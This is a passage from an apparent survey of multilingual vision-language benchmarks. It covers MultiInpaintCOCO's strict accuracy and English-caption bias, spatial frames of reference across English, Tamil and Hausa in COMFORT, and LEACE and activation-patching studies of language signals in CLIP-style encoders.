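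The strength of that defence depends on how much people within a country disagree compared with people from different countries. The tests tend to filter out such disagreement: NORMVIZ keeps only pairs on which most of its annotators from a country agree, and MaRVL drops any concept that only one person named. Liu and colleagues had criticised ImageNet for the same practice, since discarding answers without a consensus can also remove cultural variation. Publishing the individual answers, along with each annotator's region and age, would let others measure how much a country label leaves out. Until then, a high score on CVQA's Igbo questions from Nigeria shows that a model knows what a small group of Igbo speakers considered common knowledge, not that it understands Igbo culture.

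## The same fine-grained image test in fourteen languages

MaRVL uses different pictures for each language, so a lower score in Tamil than in Turkish may only mean that the Tamil pictures are harder. Translated tests avoid this problem by using the same pictures for every language. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch) is a translated test in 14 languages in which the right answer depends on one small detail of a photograph.

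*Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* (Rösch, Oswald and colleagues, 2024) introduced InpaintCOCO, the English original of this test. Student workers took a COCO photograph and typed the name of something in it, such as "fire hydrant". A program found the object's outline, and an image generator redrew that region to fit a new description, such as "yellow fire hydrant". The student then wrote a caption for the edited picture. Each edit changes an object, a colour or a size. A new object had to come from the same broad category as the old one, so a cat could become a dog but not a sofa.

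OpenAI's CLIP did far worse on size than on objects or colour. When Rösch and colleagues tested whether it could match both captions in a pair to the right pictures, it succeeded on 78% of object pairs, 62% of colour pairs and 26% of size pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

For the multilingual version, Manea and colleagues removed examples with visible flaws or edits too subtle to need a new caption, which left 953 of the 1,260 pairs. Machine translation systems drafted the captions in 13 more languages, and native speakers corrected them while looking at the images.

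### Why all four matches must be right

In one pair, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original photograph and a giraffe in the edited one. A dual encoder compares both pictures with both captions, which gives four similarity scores. With invented numbers, they might be:

| | "…feeding an elephant…" | "…feeding a giraffe…" |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant picture | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Giraffe picture | 0.29 | 0.28 |

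The model finds the right picture for each caption, since 0.30 is more than 0.29 and 0.28 is more than 0.26. It also finds the right caption for the elephant picture. For the giraffe picture it chooses the elephant caption, because that caption gets high scores with both pictures. Three of four answers are right, but the model hasn't fully separated the two scenes. Strict accuracy therefore counts a pair only if all four are right:

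$$c_{\text{strict}} = c(I_o)\,c(I_e)\,c(T_o)\,c(T_e)$$

Here $I_o$ and $T_o$ are the original image and caption, and $I_e$ and $T_e$ are the edited ones. Each factor is 1 if the model matches that item correctly and 0 otherwise.

Generative VLMs answer "left" or "right" and may favour one side, so the researchers ask them every question in both orders and count a pair as passed only if all eight answers are correct. This makes the test harder for them than for dual encoders. A dual encoder with random scores would pass one pair in six, while a generative model that guessed every time would pass one in 256.

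A model can also have low strict accuracy even if it does well on part of the test. Jina VL, the smallest generative model in the study, chose the right captions for both pictures in 67.5% of the English pairs. But its strict accuracy in English was 1.9%, mostly because it almost never succeeded when it had to choose between two pictures.

### Results by model

The table gives strict accuracy in percent for seven of the twelve models. The first four are generative and the last three are dual encoders. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for most scores.

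| Model | English | Russian | Japanese | Czech | Azerbaijani | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 VL | 72.3 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 50.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 71.4 | 68.6 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 42.5 | 55.1 |
| Aya Vision | 49.6 | 37.9 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 33.7 |
| MEXMA-SigLIP2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 72.2 | 69.8 | 46.0 | 67.2 | 39.7 | 63.2 |
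| NLLB-SigLIP Base | 67.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 54.9 |

A model's English score is a poor predictor of its scores in the other languages. Qwen 3 VL and its predecessor are less than a point apart in English but 17 points apart in Azerbaijani. SigLIP 2 Large beats MEXMA-SigLIP2 in English but trails it by 26 points in Azerbaijani.

Low scores in Azerbaijani are unsurprising because it is a lower-resource language, but all four sizes of SigLIP 2 score between 45% and 51% in Japanese, which is higher-resource. Their vision networks are unlikely to be the cause. MEXMA-SigLIP2 joins a SigLIP vision network to a different text network, and its scores barely vary between languages. Compared with SigLIP 2 So400M, whose vision network is the same size, it scores 2.7 points lower in English but 13.1 points higher in Japanese and 23.0 points higher in Azerbaijani. It also takes images at a higher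 resolution, but that should help equally in every language. The weakness therefore seems to be on the text side, though these scores can't show what goes wrong inside the network.

Outside English, NLLB-SigLIP Base does worse in languages that use the Latin alphabet. It scores at most 51.6% in the seven that do, including Vietnamese, and at least 63.5% in the six that don't. Manea and colleagues describe the model as biased against European languages, but it does well in Russian, Ukrainian and Greek.

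Gemma 3's higher score in Russian than in English doesn't show that it understands Russian better, though it is a good reason not to assume that English is always a model's best language. The margins of error for the two languages overlap, and the lead comes entirely from questions where Gemma chooses between two pictures. On those questions, its answers favoured one side more in English than in any other language, which strict accuracy penalises. With instructions in French instead of English, Gemma scored 54.2% on English captions and 53.5% on Russian ones.

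French instructions lowered most scores. Manea and colleagues write that the differences between languages followed the same patterns, but there was at least one large exception in German, where Qwen 2.5 VL fell from 69.0% to 25.2%. A generative model's score in one language can therefore depend heavily on the language of the instructions.

These are all fairly small open models, with at most about 12 billion parameters, so their scores don't indicate how well the strongest current systems would do.

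### What predicts a language's score

Most developers don't publish how much training data they used in each language, so Manea and colleagues estimated it from the amount of text in FineWeb2, a collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages. FineWeb2 has 6,400 gigabytes of Russian and 29 of Azerbaijani. Across the models, strict accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the amount of text in a language and 0.46 with the language's structural similarity to English. Manea and colleagues conclude that the volume of training data matters more than similarity.

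The evidence for that ranking is thin. With only 14 languages, a single model's correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant, and a difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. The average also combines correlations of 0.76 for Gemma 3 and 0.21 for MEXMA-SigLIP2, whose scores vary little across languages. FineWeb2 contains nearly equal amounts of German and Japanese, but SigLIP 2 Large scores 70.9% in German and 46.0% in Japanese.

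Aya Vision's results are more direct evidence that training data matters. The model scores lowest in Azerbaijani and Slovak, the only two of the 14 languages that its developers left out of its training.

### When captions in two languages compete

In the tests so far, both captions were in the same language. Another experiment pairs a picture with a correct caption in one language and a wrong caption in another. For the elephant picture, the model might have to choose between an Azerbaijani caption about an elephant and an English one about a giraffe. The researchers also swap the languages, so that the English caption is right and the Azerbaijani one is wrong.

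If $M(x,y)$ is the number of times a model rejects a correct caption in language $x$ for a wrong one in language $y$, its bias towards $x$ is

$$M_{\text{dif}}(x,y) = M(y,x) - M(x,y)$$

A model that made mistakes equally in both directions would score about zero. The bias towards English, divided by the number of test items and averaged over all models, was 0.24 against Azerbaijani, 0.15 against Slovak, 0.13 against Czech and 0.05 against Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese. It was positive against all 13 other languages.

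This can happen even in a model that makes no mistakes within either language. Suppose a dual encoder's score is the quality of the match plus a bonus that depends only on the language. When both captions are in Azerbaijani, they get the same bonus and it cancels out. But a correct Azerbaijani caption with a match of 0.30 loses to a wrong English one with a match of 0.27 if the English bonus is 0.05 larger. A photo search over captions in several languages would then rank wrong English results above correct Azerbaijani ones, and no test in a single language would reveal the problem.

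Poor understanding of a language can also produce some of this bias. A wrong English caption still describes the man and the fence correctly, so a model that understands only part of the Azerbaijani caption may reasonably choose the English one. Both problems probably contribute to Azerbaijani's large figure.

Gemma 3 is the clearest case of a language preference that low accuracy can't explain. It has the strongest bias towards English and disfavours Arabic, Greek and Ukrainian, although its strict accuracy is slightly higher in all three than in English. Qwen 3 VL shows almost no bias. The two models' average accuracies are 12 points apart, although Manea and colleagues say they are similar within single languages. This gap makes the contrast in bias less informative than it would be if the models were equally accurate.

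The bias mostly affects close decisions. When the researchers replaced the wrong caption with one from an unrelated picture, the models were right about 98% of the time and the preference for English nearly disappeared. The preference was among the strongest for a pair in which a "small" bird becomes a "tiny" one, with 161 errors in favour of English across the models and languages, compared with 13 for the elephant and giraffe pair. Many languages don't distinguish "small" from "tiny" as clearly as English does, so some of these errors may come from the translation.

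### Shared errors and exceptions

Findings from English are more useful for other languages if models fail on the same items in those languages. To check this, the researchers compared each model's answers between languages using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. When models chose between two captions, kappa with English averaged 0.88 for Russian, 0.87 for German, and 0.80 for Japanese.

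Some of that agreement comes from correct answers. If a model were right 90% of the time in both languages and its errors were unrelated, kappa would still be about 0.64. The values for English with Russian and German are well above this, which means many of the errors must fall on the same items. A model that gets an item wrong in English will probably get it wrong in Russian too. This is evidence that findings about fine-grained recognition generalise between well-supported languages.

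Results agree across languages partly because the pictures are the same, and an unclear edit is unclear in every language. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about pictures from other places. Agreement is also lower for Azerbaijani, at 0.62 to 0.65 with every other language, and SigLIP 2's answers in Japanese differ from its answers in other languages. An average over models and languages would hide these exceptions, so a researcher extending an English result to Japanese has to test the particular model in Japanese.

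### What translation holds fixed and what it hides

In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) reviewed 23 multilingual test sets and found that about two thirds rely on translation. The main advantage of translation is that scores in different languages are directly comparable, but the translated text may not represent what speakers of a language would talk about.

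*MultiInpaintCOCO* has both properties. Its photographs are still largely North American, and Manea and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a model handles a language well in its own cultural setting. A model that scores well in Hindi can match Hindi captions to scenes from American homes and streets, but it may still do badly on photographs of kitchens in Lucknow.

The objects come from COCO's list of 80 categories, which includes frisbees, hot dogs and baseball gloves but no saris or rickshaws. Manea and Libovický found no dataset that combines translated text with different pictures for each region. Such a dataset would isolate the effect of image origin, as *MultiInpaintCOCO* isolates the effect of language.

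Translation can also change the difficulty of a test. In an example from *MultiInpaintCOCO*, the Japanese captions for the elephant and the giraffe differ only in the animal, but the Azerbaijani ones also use two different verbs for "feed", so the pair is no longer minimal. The researchers didn't measure the quality of their translations and assumed that low scores reflect the models' abilities. But MEXMA-SigLIP2 scores 65.7% on the Azerbaijani captions, within about two points of its English score, so bad translations can't be the main reason that other models score below 40% on them.

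Studies of text-only tests suggest the risk is real when nobody corrects the translations. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked translation errors to lower accuracy, even after accounting for whether the model could answer the question in English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found a science question that translates "bi-flagellate" into a word that doesn't exist in Icelandic, the language of the test.

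A correctly translated test may still measure the wrong things. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that test scores aligned more closely with local people's judgements when the test was made for the language (0.68) than when it was translated (0.47).

### VALSE translated without human correction

In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025) translated VALSE from English into nine languages without the help of native speakers. A translation model produced 25 versions of each caption. A program removed any in the wrong language, then another model estimated the quality of the rest and selected the best. The researchers then tested whether multilingual CLIP models score the true caption higher than the foil.

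The table shows the accuracy of their fine-tuned model in percent, where guessing would give 50%.

| What the foil changes | English | German | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noun | 95.0 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| Whether something is present | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| A spatial relation | 66.5 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Average of all tests | 69.7 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 60.6 |

On average, models appear to do almost as well in German and Chinese as in English, but the losses are concentrated in particular kinds of meaning, while noun recognition carries over well. *MultiInpaintCOCO* reports only one combined score for objects, colours and sizes, so the average could hide poor results on sizes in a language where models do well on objects.

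VALSE's translated scores are harder to interpret than those of *MultiInpaintCOCO*. Each VALSE item has only one picture, so a model that scores the true caption higher whatever the picture shows gets the item right. Strict accuracy on *MultiInpaintCOCO* rules this out, because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. VALSE's automatic quality check also rates captions one at a time, so it may miss a translation that removes the difference between a caption and its foil. For example, a Korean translation that loses the "no" in "there are no people" may still be fluent. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation can introduce biases.

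They also used MaRVL, whose captions native speakers wrote, to compare giving the original captions to their multilingual model with translating them into English for an English-only model. On the harder of two matching tasks, the English-only model did better in Tamil (85.3% against 77.5%) and Swahili (70.1% against 65.3%), while the multilingual model did better in Turkish (86.0% against 79.1%). For some lower-resource languages, then, translation errors may hurt performance less than the multilingual model's weakness in the original language.

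In the translated VALSE, spatial relations are the most consistent weakness. Accuracy is between 53.3% and 58.9% in all nine languages, compared with 66.5% in English. The models may have learned fewer spatial words in those languages, or prepositions such as "on" and "above" may have been mistranslated. Without native speakers to check the prepositions, there is no way to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

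## Spatial words in English, Tamil and Hausa

Even a correct translation of a spatial question can change its right answer. Suppose a cat sits between a viewer and a tree. English speakers would say the cat is in front of the tree, but speakers of Hausa, a West African language, would normally use the word for "behind", as Levinson (1996) explains in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*. A test that translates the English question into Hausa but keeps the English answer will therefore have the wrong answer for many Hausa speakers.

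*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced COMFORT, a test of which of these conventions VLMs follow. Nine models were tested in English, and one of them, GPT-4o, was tested in 109 languages.

### Frames of reference

A frame of reference is the coordinate system that gives a spatial word its direction. One COMFORT picture shows a basketball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. These descriptions use the frames of the viewer, the addressee (the person being spoken to) and the object, respectively. English speakers who don't name a viewpoint usually mean the viewer's.

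Some languages rely on fixed directions instead. Levinson describes speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language in Mexico, who would ask for the "uphill" cup on a level table, meaning the one roughly to the south. Tzeltal has no way to say that a boy is in front of a tree. COMFORT leaves out fixed directions because they cause little ambiguity.

A ball or a tree has no front of its own, so speakers who use the viewer's frame have to project the viewer's axes onto it. There are three ways to do this:

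- **Reflected:** the object faces the viewer like a mirror image, so its left is on the viewer's left.
- **Rotated:** the object faces the viewer like another person, so its left is on the viewer's right.
- **Translated:** the object faces the same way as the viewer, like the next person in a queue, so its front is the far side.

Zhang and colleagues assign the reflected convention to English, the rotated one to Tamil and the translated one to Hausa. The table shows how speakers using each convention would describe a red ball's position relative to a blue one.

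| Where the red ball is | Reflected | Rotated | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the viewer and the blue ball | in front | in front | behind |
| Beyond the blue ball | behind | behind | in front |
| On the viewer's left of the blue ball | left | right | left |
| On the viewer's right of the blue ball | right | left | right |

The English and Tamil conventions differ only on left and right, and the English and Hausa ones only on front and behind.

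### Measuring which convention a model follows

In the simplest part of COMFORT, a red ball circles a blue one in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures. For each picture, the researchers ask the model whether the red ball is in front of the blue ball from the camera's viewpoint, and record how much probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no". They repeat this for "behind", "left" and "right". Many models lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, so the researchers rescale each model's probabilities to run from 0 to 1.

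They then compare the rescaled probability $\hat{p}$ with a reference curve:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{p}_i - \frac{\cos\theta_i + 1}{2}\right)^2}$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the red ball's position and the direction the word denotes under the convention being tested. The curve is 1 when the ball is exactly in that direction, 0.5 when it is off to the side and 0 when it is on the opposite side. A lower error means a better fit to that convention. The paper multiplies the errors by 100, and random answers give an error of about 46.

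Rescaling can reveal sensitivity to position that isn't apparent from a model's answers. In the word-by-word results, LLaVA-1.5-7B had 47.2% accuracy on every word, the score it would get by always answering "yes". But its probability of "yes" rose and fell with the ball's position, and its error for the reflected convention was only 20.7.

The error is better suited to comparing conventions within one model than to ranking models, because it penalises confidence. A model that gave a firm and correct "yes" or "no" for all 36 positions would still have an error of about 24, since the curve changes gradually while the model's answers switch abruptly. GPT-4o had a higher error than LLaVA-1.5-7B (27.4) although it was right 89.2% of the time.

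In English, answers from six of the nine models clearly fit the reflected convention best. GPT-4o's error was 27.4 under the reflected convention, 49.7 under the translated and 55.5 under the rotated. Answers from the other three models, all from the BLIP family, fit no convention clearly better than the others and were close to chance.

A second set of pictures replaces the blue ball with something that has its own front, such as a car, a horse or a laptop, and adds a woman as the addressee. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, the same six models tended to answer from the camera's. When it specified the woman's or the object's viewpoint, accuracy was close to 50% for every model. These models therefore have difficulty switching frames even in English.

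### GPT-4o in 109 languages

For the multilingual test, Zhang and colleagues translated the questions with Google Translate and used the second set of pictures, without naming a viewpoint. To save computing time, they kept only the front, back, left and right positions of the ball. The table gives GPT-4o's errors for the three conventions in the viewer's frame. The last column shows what a model would score if it always gave firm answers that followed the English convention.

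| Convention | English | Tamil | Hausa | Firm answers, English convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 35.4 |
| Rotated | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Translated | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 57.2 |

The reflected convention, which English uses, fits GPT-4o's answers best in all three languages. In Tamil, its error is 14.8 points lower than the error of the rotated convention, which the paper assigns to Tamil speakers. In Hausa, its error is 12.0 points lower than the error of the translated convention. Firm answers would produce a gap of 21.8 points, so GPT-4o does not follow the English convention fully consistently in Tamil or Hausa.

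That weaker fit is more likely to come from GPT-4o's poorer understanding of Hausa than from partly learning the local conventions. If it had partly learned them, the translated convention should fit better in Hausa than in other languages, but that convention's error is 53.0 in Hausa, 52.4 in Swahili and 47.4 in Igbo.

In nearly all the other languages, the answers also favoured the viewer's frame, but in a few, such as Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, they were close to random. Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes for this preference. People usually look at pictures on a screen from the viewer's position, and developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated captions, which would carry English conventions into other languages.

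### What an English answer key does to a probe

Suppose a researcher translates the question about the two balls into Hausa but keeps the English answers. GPT-4o's answer that the nearer ball is in front would be marked correct, although many Hausa speakers would describe the farther ball as in front. A model that always followed the Hausa convention would get every question about front and behind wrong. If the other half of the questions were about left and right, and it got those right, it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Reporting each word separately would reveal the problem, because a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would score about 50% on front and behind, not 0%.

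Linear probes have a different weakness. If a probe is trained on a model's image activations to tell "in front" from "behind", switching from the English to the Hausa convention swaps the two labels. A probe retrained on the swapped labels only has to reverse its direction, so it will be exactly as accurate as before. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations encode which ball is nearer, but not which convention the model follows when it reads or writes Hausa. Determining the convention requires a test that uses the Hausa words.

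A researcher who only wants to know whether a model represents position can avoid the disputed words. The captioning rules in *ZoomGain* (2026) forbid "front" and "behind" for things with no inherent front, such as poles, boxes and trees, and require wording based on distance from the camera or position in the image. "Nearer to the camera" means the same thing under all three conventions. But a test with this wording can't show whether a model uses "in front of" as Hausa speakers do, and that matters more to someone asking the model for directions in Hausa.

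### Weaknesses in the evidence

The human conventions in COMFORT come from earlier linguistic research, and Zhang and colleagues didn't show their pictures to Tamil or Hausa speakers. The conventions are also less strict than their labels make them seem. Zhang and colleagues note that Hausa permits the English-like reading, though speakers favour it less. Levinson says the Tamil word for "left" would mean the viewer's right "on the relevant interpretation", which implies that there are others. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of speakers of Indigenous languages in which those who knew Spanish better used the reflected convention more in their native language. Bilingual Hausa speakers who use a lot of English might likewise use it more in Hausa.

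The choice of pictures is a bigger problem for the comparison. The three projections matter most for objects without a front, but the multilingual test used cars, horses and other objects that have one. A Hausa speaker might well use the car's own front. GPT-4o was also least consistent on the words that separate Hausa from English. In the full English test with these pictures, its error for "behind" was 38.3 in the viewer's frame and 36.7 in the object's, so its answers did not fit the viewer's frame better. Repeating the 109-language test with the two balls would give a clearer result.

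Machine translation adds some uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts by translating them back into English, and dropped 23 of the original 132 languages because their prompts failed this check or GPT-4o didn't answer "yes" or "no". Back-translation can catch a garbled sentence but not a difference in convention, because the Hausa word for "in front of" translates back as "in front of" whichever side it denotes. A native speaker could also say whether the question sounds natural.

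The finding that GPT-4o leaned towards the English convention in nearly every language still holds. But the claim that it answers Tamil and Hausa speakers wrongly becomes less certain, because nobody has measured how often those speakers would disagree with it on the same pictures.

### How much speakers of one language vary

Beller, Singmann and colleagues measured this for four other languages in *Turn around to have a look?* (2015). They showed participants sketches of a person looking at two objects and asked them to describe where one object was relative to the other from that person's viewpoint. The table shows how often, in percent, participants used each convention for objects without a front. The columns don't add up to 100, partly because the researchers calculated each figure only from sketches where that convention gives a unique answer.

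| Convention | German | American English | Mandarin Chinese | Tongan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 79.7 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 11.5 |
| Translated | 8.7 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 54.8 |
| Rotated | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

Even Americans used the translated convention instead of the "English" one about a quarter of the time. In Mandarin the "English" convention was a minority choice, so the problem with answer keys isn't confined to lower-resource languages. *Variability in the Alignment of Number and Space Across Languages and Tasks* describes Norwegian and Japanese speakers as using both the reflected and the translated conventions.

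The samples were small and consisted mostly of students, and the Chinese group was 36 people from one Shanghai university. The exact percentages may not hold for Mandarin speakers in general. But a test that allows only one answer in Mandarin would mark many people wrong whichever convention it used.

An alternative is to compare a model's answers with the spread of answers that people give. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, for words such as "this" and "that". They rendered pictures of a disk on a long table at 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 metres and asked four open models to describe it in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An earlier study had recorded which words native speakers chose at similar distances. For each distance, the researchers calculated how far the model's probabilities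 $P$ were from the human ones $Q$:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,M) + D(Q\,\|\,M)}{2}}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if the model chooses each word as often as people do, so reproducing real disagreement between speakers doesn't increase it.

The models matched human usage poorly. Japanese speakers mostly say *kono* for a near object, *sono* for one at a middle distance and *ano* for a far one. Qwen3-VL 32B preferred *kono* at all three distances, and the other three models preferred *sono*. Of the 15 combinations of model and language with enough data, only Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese were closer to human usage than choosing between the words at random.

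However, Watanabe and colleagues used one prompt and only 60 pictures, and counted only answers that named the disk's colour and shape correctly. Gemma 3 4B named both correctly for only 12 pictures in Japanese. The results are therefore weaker evidence for how the models rank in each language than for the finding that they ignore distance.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 109-language comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether these models still follow the English convention in Hausa. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) retests whether models can adopt another viewpoint, using scenes based on COMFORT. On left-right questions that require this, GPT-4o scored 41.0%, Qwen2.5-VL 43.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 43.7%, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

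GPT-5 had the same weakness. In *Keep it SymPL* (2026), it answered at least 89% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint but only 43.6% from another viewpoint, on COMFORT-style pictures with visual illusions. Scores below 50% suggest that the models sometimes answer from the camera's viewpoint regardless of the question. A model that can't switch from the camera's viewpoint when asked may also have difficulty adopting a different convention for another language, but this is an untested guess.

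Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested language models on viewpoint questions in eight languages, using written descriptions of rooms instead of pictures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts in English and about 23% on viewpoint questions. People given the same text got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages, so the format is very hard. Each question specifies the frame of reference, so the test can't show which one a model assumes by default.

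### Spatial information in the middle layers

A probe that uses only a model's final vector could also miss spatial information from earlier layers. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested dual encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. They cut each image into tiles, shuffled them and ran the models on the intact and shuffled versions. They then moved the vectors for the shuffled tiles back to their original places and compared them with the vectors from the intact image. The two sets differed in the middle layers, so those layers were sensitive to where things were. Shuffling barely changed the final vector.

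Similarly, in the text network, translations of the same sentence were closer together in the middle layers than in the last one. An and colleagues used both findings to improve multilingual spatial grounding, which means marking the part of an image that a phrase in any of several languages describes. They averaged the middle-layer vectors of a phrase and its translations, fed the average back into the text network, and used the middle layers of the image network to help choose the region. Without retraining, the average overlap between the chosen and correct regions rose from 42.4% to 49.6% across nine translated test sets. Some of the gain may come simply from giving the model several translations of each phrase.

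These test sets use the English answer for every language. For a translation of "the dog in front of the tree", the region marked correct is the one an English speaker would choose, even where speakers of the other language would mean a different dog. Averaging the translations inside the model relies on the same assumption, because it treats every difference between languages as noise. This would help with a mistranslated noun, but it could also remove a real difference between the English and Hausa meanings of "in front of".

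## A language signal that probes can read but that does not cause the errors

A linear probe can tell which language a caption is in from the model's final vector for that caption. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, by Donghoon Han, SungHyun Moon and colleagues at the company Dnotitia, tests whether this language signal causes poor results in lower-resource languages by taking up room that the model needs for meaning, and concludes that it does not.

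They examined the text networks of MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 with 1,000 photographs from XM3600. For each photograph, the model has to pick the right caption out of 1,000 in one language. MetaCLIP 2 averages 78.1% accuracy across six higher-resource languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean) and 44.1% across five lower-resource ones (Swahili, Bengali, Telugu, Hindi and Filipino). SigLIP 2 averages 63.3% and 21.7%. "Lower-resource" here means rare in web-scale image-text data, so Hindi is in the second group despite its hundreds of millions of speakers.

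The researchers trained the language probe on translated COCO captions in 13 languages and tested it on XM3600, so it couldn't succeed by learning the quirks of one dataset. The probe identified the correct language 99.8% of the time for MetaCLIP 2 and 99.7% for SigLIP 2. Random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time.

Such signals are also common in text-only models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed every layer of six language models for five languages. In Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 20%, no better than guessing, to 99.8% after the first block. They also give 99.8% as the average over all models, but the averages in their table run from 85.5% to 96.2%. They did not test whether the signal affects what the models do, and recommend experiments that would.

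### Erasing the signal with LEACE

Han and colleagues used LEACE, a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) designed to erase a property so that no linear probe can detect it. Subtracting only the direction one probe finds is not enough, because a second probe may find the property along a slightly different direction.

It relies on a theorem: no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every class. A linear probe's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every caption were replaced by the average vector of its language. If those averages coincide, the probe has nothing to tell the languages apart by. LEACE makes them coincide with the formula

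$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $x$ is a caption's vector and $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions linked to language, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula isolates the part of the vector that varies with language and subtracts it. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit removes the property while changing the vectors less in average squared distance. With 13 languages, LEACE removes at most 12 directions.

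The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, if it is judged by how well it ranks examples. LEACE also isn't guaranteed to remove information that a non-linear probe could read.

If the language signal were crowding out meaning, removing it should have improved retrieval. The probe's accuracy fell to between 3% and 5%, but MetaCLIP 2's average in the lower-resource languages went from 44.1% to 43.0%, and SigLIP 2's from 21.7% to 21.6%. Removing 12 random directions instead gave 43.6% and 21.8%. (The probe could fall below the guessing rate because the researchers fitted LEACE to COCO captions and tested it on XM3600.)

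An older method, which finds and removes one set of directions after another, gave a similar result. After it had removed 128 directions, the probe was still right about half the time, and retrieval in the lower-resource languages had dropped by at most half a point. The researchers also trained a neural network to erase the signal non-linearly, but a new classifier could still identify the language of 97.5% of MetaCLIP 2's altered vectors, and retrieval got much worse. The role of non-linear signals therefore remains unknown.

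LEACE was unlikely to make much difference in this task, because captions compete only with others in the same language. Any signal they all share cancels out, like the language bonus in the earlier example of Azerbaijani and English captions. The cancellation is only approximate, because the models also scale each vector to length one, but a shared language signal could hardly have caused the errors.

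That strengthens the conclusion, but only for caption searches within one language, because Han and colleagues report the LEACE test only for those. The signal may still harm mixed-language searches, for instance by contributing to the preference for English captions in *MultiInpaintCOCO*.

### Replacing a caption's summary state

After ruling out the final language signal, Han and colleagues used activation patching to look for the problem earlier in the text network. MetaCLIP 2 processes a caption in 24 blocks. A marker at the end of the caption gathers information from the words as it passes through the blocks. The model makes its final vector only from the marker's state, which we call the caption's summary state.

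For a photograph with a Swahili and an English caption, the experiment works like this:

1. Run the English caption through the network and save its summary state after every block.
2. Run the Swahili caption, and stop when three blocks are left.
3. Overwrite the Swahili summary state with the English one from the same depth. Leave the states of the Swahili words as they are.
4. Run the last three blocks, in which the summary state can still take in information from the Swahili words.
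5. Use the resulting vector in place of the Swahili caption's own, and measure retrieval as before.

The researchers repeated this with the summary state of a French caption, and with the average of the states from all six higher-resource languages. The table shows MetaCLIP 2's accuracy in percent.

| Language | No patch | English state | French state | Average of six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
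| Swahili | 22.1 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 88.0 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 91.8 |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance. In SigLIP 2, the English state raised the average for the same languages from 21.7% to 66.6%, and the effect also appeared in three other dual encoders.

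Han and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the summary state. In their account, the state follows a different path through the network in each language, and in lower-resource languages that path strays so far from the English one that the last blocks can't process the state properly. They name the amount of data and the way the models split words into pieces as possible causes, but don't claim to know why this happens in training.

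### What the English state brings with it

The patch moves the Swahili state to a more familiar region, but it also adds whatever information the model extracted from the English caption, which may contain details that the Swahili caption lacks.

Thapliyal and colleagues had the XM3600 captions written independently in each language. The two captions that Han and colleagues call "parallel" are therefore not translations of each other, although the word usually means that one is. For example, one Spanish caption of the cars in the Porsche Museum mentions the number 42 on a small silver racing car, while neither English caption mentions a number. A detail like this makes it much easier to match a caption to its photograph.

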